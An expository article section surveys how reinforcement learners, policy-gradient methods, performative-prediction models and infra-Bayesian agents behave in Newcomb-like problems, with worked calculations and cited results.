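The outcome also depends on how the players learn. Benaïm and colleagues describe a method by Dean Foster and Peyton Young in which each player tests a hypothesis about the opponents' strategies and replaces it when the evidence against it is strong enough. With suitable settings, the players stay close to some Nash equilibrium most of the time in any game. However, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists guaranteed convergence among the things that known theorems rule out for *uncoupled* learning, in which no player's method uses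 the other players' payoffs.

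## Learners that evaluate the whole policy

A value-based learner two-boxes in Newcomb's problem because it estimates the value of each action but not of its whole policy. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing for any fixed policy, but a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average. A process that compared whole policies by their average earnings would therefore favour one-boxing.

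### Evolution among types

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, modelled such a process. In their model, predictors randomly meet people whose types they can observe and whose choices they have to predict. One type accounts for its own predictability when it calculates expected utilities and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. Evolution favours the one-boxers, and Albert and Heiner use an explicit causal analysis to prove that this result doesn't depend on unusual assumptions about causation.

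Suppose each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one-boxers earn 10 and two-boxers earn 5, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles every generation. If one-boxers start as 1% of the population, they become the majority after seven generations.

This happens only if the predictors can see each person's type. If they know only what share of the population one-boxes, and fill the opaque box with that probability, two-boxers always earn 5 more than one-boxers. Two-boxers then take over, and average earnings fall to 5. The value-based learner is in the same situation, with its probability of one-boxing in place of the population's share of one-boxers.

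*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a similar explanation of why causal decision theory does badly here. The theory's causal map of the problem leaves out the agent's decision function, which the predictor responds to.

### Repeating what has worked

Learning can also favour one-boxing. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) showed that a learner facing a series of similar Newcomblike problems behaves as evidential decision theory recommends if it repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards. Oesterheld called the proof trivial.

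A Q-value is also a record of the rewards that followed a choice, so the two results differ in what the learner keeps records about. Bell and colleagues explain that in earlier work of this kind the learner assigns values to whatever it chooses, such as a policy, while their own learner chooses a policy but assigns values to actions.

Suppose that each month a learner picks one of eleven policies, which one-box 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time, and records its average reward. If the predictor knows which policy is in use, one-boxing every time averages 10 and no other policy averages more than 9.5, so the learner will come to one-box. When choosing between the black box and the white one, such a learner could also settle on tossing a coin, which earns about $250,000 but is not ratifiable.

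The drawback of evaluating whole policies is that there are so many of them. In an environment with ten states and two actions, a value-based learner needs 20 Q-values. A learner that evaluates whole policies, with eleven possible settings for each state, has 11¹⁰ policies to consider, or about 26 billion. As a possible way around this, Bell and colleagues mention training a network to predict expected reward from a description of the policy. In principle such a learner avoids the problems of ordinary Q-values, but they leave open how practical it would be.

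### Who assigns the reward

So far the learner's reward has been money. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent whose reward is a score from an overseer, who estimates how well the agent's decision turned out. Oesterheld left out the learning process and assumed the agent already has a model of the world and makes a single decision.

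Suppose the prizes are the original ones and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the overseer can see how much money the agent has made, the score is that amount, and the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

Now suppose the overseer sees only the action, because the money goes straight into an investment that nobody observes. An overseer who reasons evidentially estimates that a one-boxer has made 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and a two-boxer $101,000, and uses these estimates as the scores. The action causes the score, so even a causal agent takes one box. An overseer who reasons causally scores two-boxing $1,000 higher, so even an evidential agent takes both. A value-based learner would learn to take whichever action the overseer scores higher, since each action would have a fixed score.

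Once the agent has acted, causal and evidential theorists agree about how much money it has probably made, so $900,000 and $101,000 are the accurate scores. But these scores lead the agent to take one box, which causal theorists consider a mistake. A causal overseer therefore has to either give inaccurate scores or accept what they regard as bad decisions.

Designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail would have to have the overseer assign rewards before seeing any results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning.

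### What a policy gradient measures

Many learning systems use *policy gradients*, which adjust the policy's parameters a little at a time in the direction that seems to raise the average reward. Bell and colleagues left these methods for future work. A short calculation shows that the ordinary version moves away from one-boxing, which may be surprising because it acts on the policy directly.

The policy earns 5 + 5p, so the true slope is +5 and the learner should raise p. The ordinary method estimates the slope from the learner's actions and rewards. It multiplies each reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, which is 1/p for one-boxing and −1/(1 − p) for two-boxing. One-boxing happens with probability p and pays 10p on average, while two-boxing happens with probability 1 − p and pays 5 + 10p. The average estimate is therefore

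p × 10p × 1/p − (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) × 1/(1 − p) = 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5.

To see why the sign is wrong, let q be the probability of one-boxing that the predictor expects. The policy then earns

p × 10q + (1 − p)(5 + 10q) = 5 + 10q − 5p.

Raising p alone has a slope of −5, and raising q alone has a slope of +10. Since the predictor knows the policy, q rises with p and the true slope is −5 + 10 = +5. The ordinary method assumes the environment doesn't respond to the policy, so it leaves out the +10. More data won't correct this. Subtracting a typical reward from each reward, a common way to reduce noise, won't either, because it doesn't change the average estimate.

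Suppose the learner uses the softmax form p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and moves θ by a tenth of the estimated slope at each update. The slope in θ is −5p(1 − p). On average, a learner that starts by one-boxing 90% of the time takes about 27 updates to fall to 50%, and one that starts at 99% takes about 220. The decline is slower from 99% because the learner rarely tries two-boxing.

The missing 10 also has a meaning in decision theory. A predictor that draws an action from the learner's policy is in effect consulting a copy of the learner. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes Newcomblike problems using such "dependants", whose policies are functions of the agent's. The question in its title is whether a causal reasoner could justify the best policy by changing its beliefs about its own place in the world. In this example it could. One-boxing loses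 5 if the reasoner is the learner facing the boxes, but gains 10 for that learner if the reasoner is the predictor's copy. A causal reasoner should therefore one-box if it cares about that learner's winnings and thinks it has more than a one in three chance of being the copy.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers have separately studied the gap between what a learner settles on and what would be best. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

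Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. The two main definitions are:

- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible average error when each model is judged on the data it produces itself, so that θ is judged on D(θ).
- A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ*), the data that θ* produces.

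Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a bank. Suppose that 70% of the bank's risky borrowers and 30% of its safe ones would pay late if it forecast a 50% chance of late payment for everyone. Each 10 percentage points that a group's forecast moves away from 50% shifts the group's actual rate 2 points in the same direction. The bank wants to minimise its average squared error and treats the two groups symmetrically.

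| Forecast for risky borrowers | Share who then pay late | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

A bank that starts at 70% and keeps refitting its model to the latest data will forecast 74%, then 74.8%, approaching 75%. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, so refitting no longer changes it. The optimal forecast exaggerates the risk, but it has a lower average error because it makes the borrowers' behaviour more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

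Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and the data don't change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never converge. They also proved that stable and optimal models are close together under similar conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest possible error. Newcomb's problem is similar, since two-boxing every time is stable but earns less than any other policy.

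An optimal model is also harder to recognise. A later article, *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once in use.

### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended these definitions to learners that act. A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces, and optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded. A ratifiable policy is also optimal in the environment it produces, so it is an equilibrium, although Mandal and colleagues write that the setting of Bell and colleagues' paper "doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium".

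One example from Mandal and colleagues has a single state and two actions. If the learner takes action a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and b gives 0.5 + εθ. Let ε be 0.2. Action b gives the higher reward whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy is to take b every time, which yields 0.5. Taking a with probability 0.25 yields more, 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.525. Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty term, but they did not offer a method for finding the optimal policy.

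Later work supports the policy-gradient calculation. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) calls a policy *locally stable* if no small shift between actions would raise its reward in the current environment. It proves that a policy is locally stable exactly when the gradient, calculated with the environment held fixed, has no direction of improvement. In Newcomb's problem, the only locally stable policy is to two-box every time. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) proves that when several learners each follow their own policy gradient in a certain class of games, they come close to a stable equilibrium at some point during training. The guaranteed margin depends on how strongly the environment responds to their policies.

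Many other learning methods have the same tendency. A standard measure of a learner's success is its *external regret*, which is how much more the best fixed choice would have earned over the same rounds if everything else had stayed the same. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proved that any algorithm whose average external regret shrinks to zero converges to performative stability. A learner that always one-boxes has an external regret of 5 a round, because two-boxing would have earned 15 instead of 10 from boxes that the predictor had already filled, while a learner that always two-boxes has no external regret. So in this problem, any learner guaranteed to have low external regret is also guaranteed to two-box.

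Farina and Perdomo's theorem needs no assumption about how the data respond to the model, because the stable solution may be a mixture of models. A mixture can be nearly stable even when no single policy is stable. Suppose Death always goes to whichever city you are more likely to choose, so no policy is ratifiable. On half of all days, chosen at random, you stay in Damascus with probability 51%, and on the others with probability 49%. Death responds to each day's policy, so you earn 4.9 a day on average. Any fixed policy would have earned an average of 5 against the same movements of Death, so the mixture is within 0.1 of being stable.

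This approach works less well when the learner's actions affect which state comes next. Mandal proves that a mixture of policies can still reach local stability, no matter how the environment responds. But Mandal also gives an example where every mixture falls short of full stability by at least a fixed amount.

### Methods that reach the optimum

To find the optimal policy, a learner has to measure how the environment responds to its policy or have a model of that response. In *Performative Policy Gradient* (2025), Basu, Das and colleagues proved a version of the policy gradient theorem for environments that respond to the policy, and built a learning algorithm on it. In Newcomb's problem, the correct gradient includes the missing 10.

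In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) estimate the slope by comparing the total rewards of nearby policies. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing 80% of the time earns 9 and one-boxing 90% of the time earns 9.5, which gives the correct slope of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The predictor has to respond to each trial policy before the learner measures its reward. Their algorithm is the first proven to approach the optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required.

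Their guarantee holds only if the environment responds smoothly and the learner visits every state often enough. The learner receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, which rewards it for acting randomly, and λ must be large compared with the environment's response. With rewards in Newcomb's problem rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their formula requires λ to be at least about 3.8. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus then one-boxes only 52% of the time. A much smaller bonus would also work in this problem, because the objective has only one peak whatever λ is, but the general theorem doesn't cover that case.

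### Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent that already knows how its environment responds can calculate the value of each policy without trying it. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built agents that choose policies by this kind of calculation. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decision-making for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility. Each agent keeps a set of hypotheses. For each policy on a finite list, it calculates the expected reward under every hypothesis. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

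In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. On average, one-boxing every time earns 10α dollars and two-boxing every time earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of this threshold. With a 90% accurate predictor, the best policy is to one-box every time, which earns $9. A value-based learner could settle only on two-boxing, which earns $2, because two-boxing pays $1 more than one-boxing under any given policy.

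Aryal and colleagues did not run a value-based learner on this problem, however. They gave their own agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. The agent one-boxes because it compares whole policies, and an agent that maximised ordinary expected reward over the same list of policies would also one-box.

The worst-case rule matters in their experiments with *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown chances of reward. In one experiment, arm 1's chance of paying off is between 30% and 70% and arm 2's is between 40% and 80%, and these chances may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if arm 1 keeps paying more, because past rewards don't help predict the next one. An ordinary Bayesian agent might pull either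 arm, depending on its prior, though a uniform prior would also favour arm 2.

Another experiment has one arm that gives a reward 70% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the first arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Regret here is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for the true world.

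| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesian agents that use Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. Those with the wrong prior had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent that expected safety, because the infra-Bayesian agent was cautious.

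Aryal and colleagues give no running times. They save computation by storing only the extreme points of the agent's set of hypotheses, since the worst case always lies at one of them. But the agent still evaluates every policy on its list at each of these points at every step. That is easy with a single state and two actions, but the list would grow as fast as the number of policies, which reaches 26 billion in the ten-state example. They tested the agents only on problems with one state and small sets of hypotheses, and left larger problems to future work.
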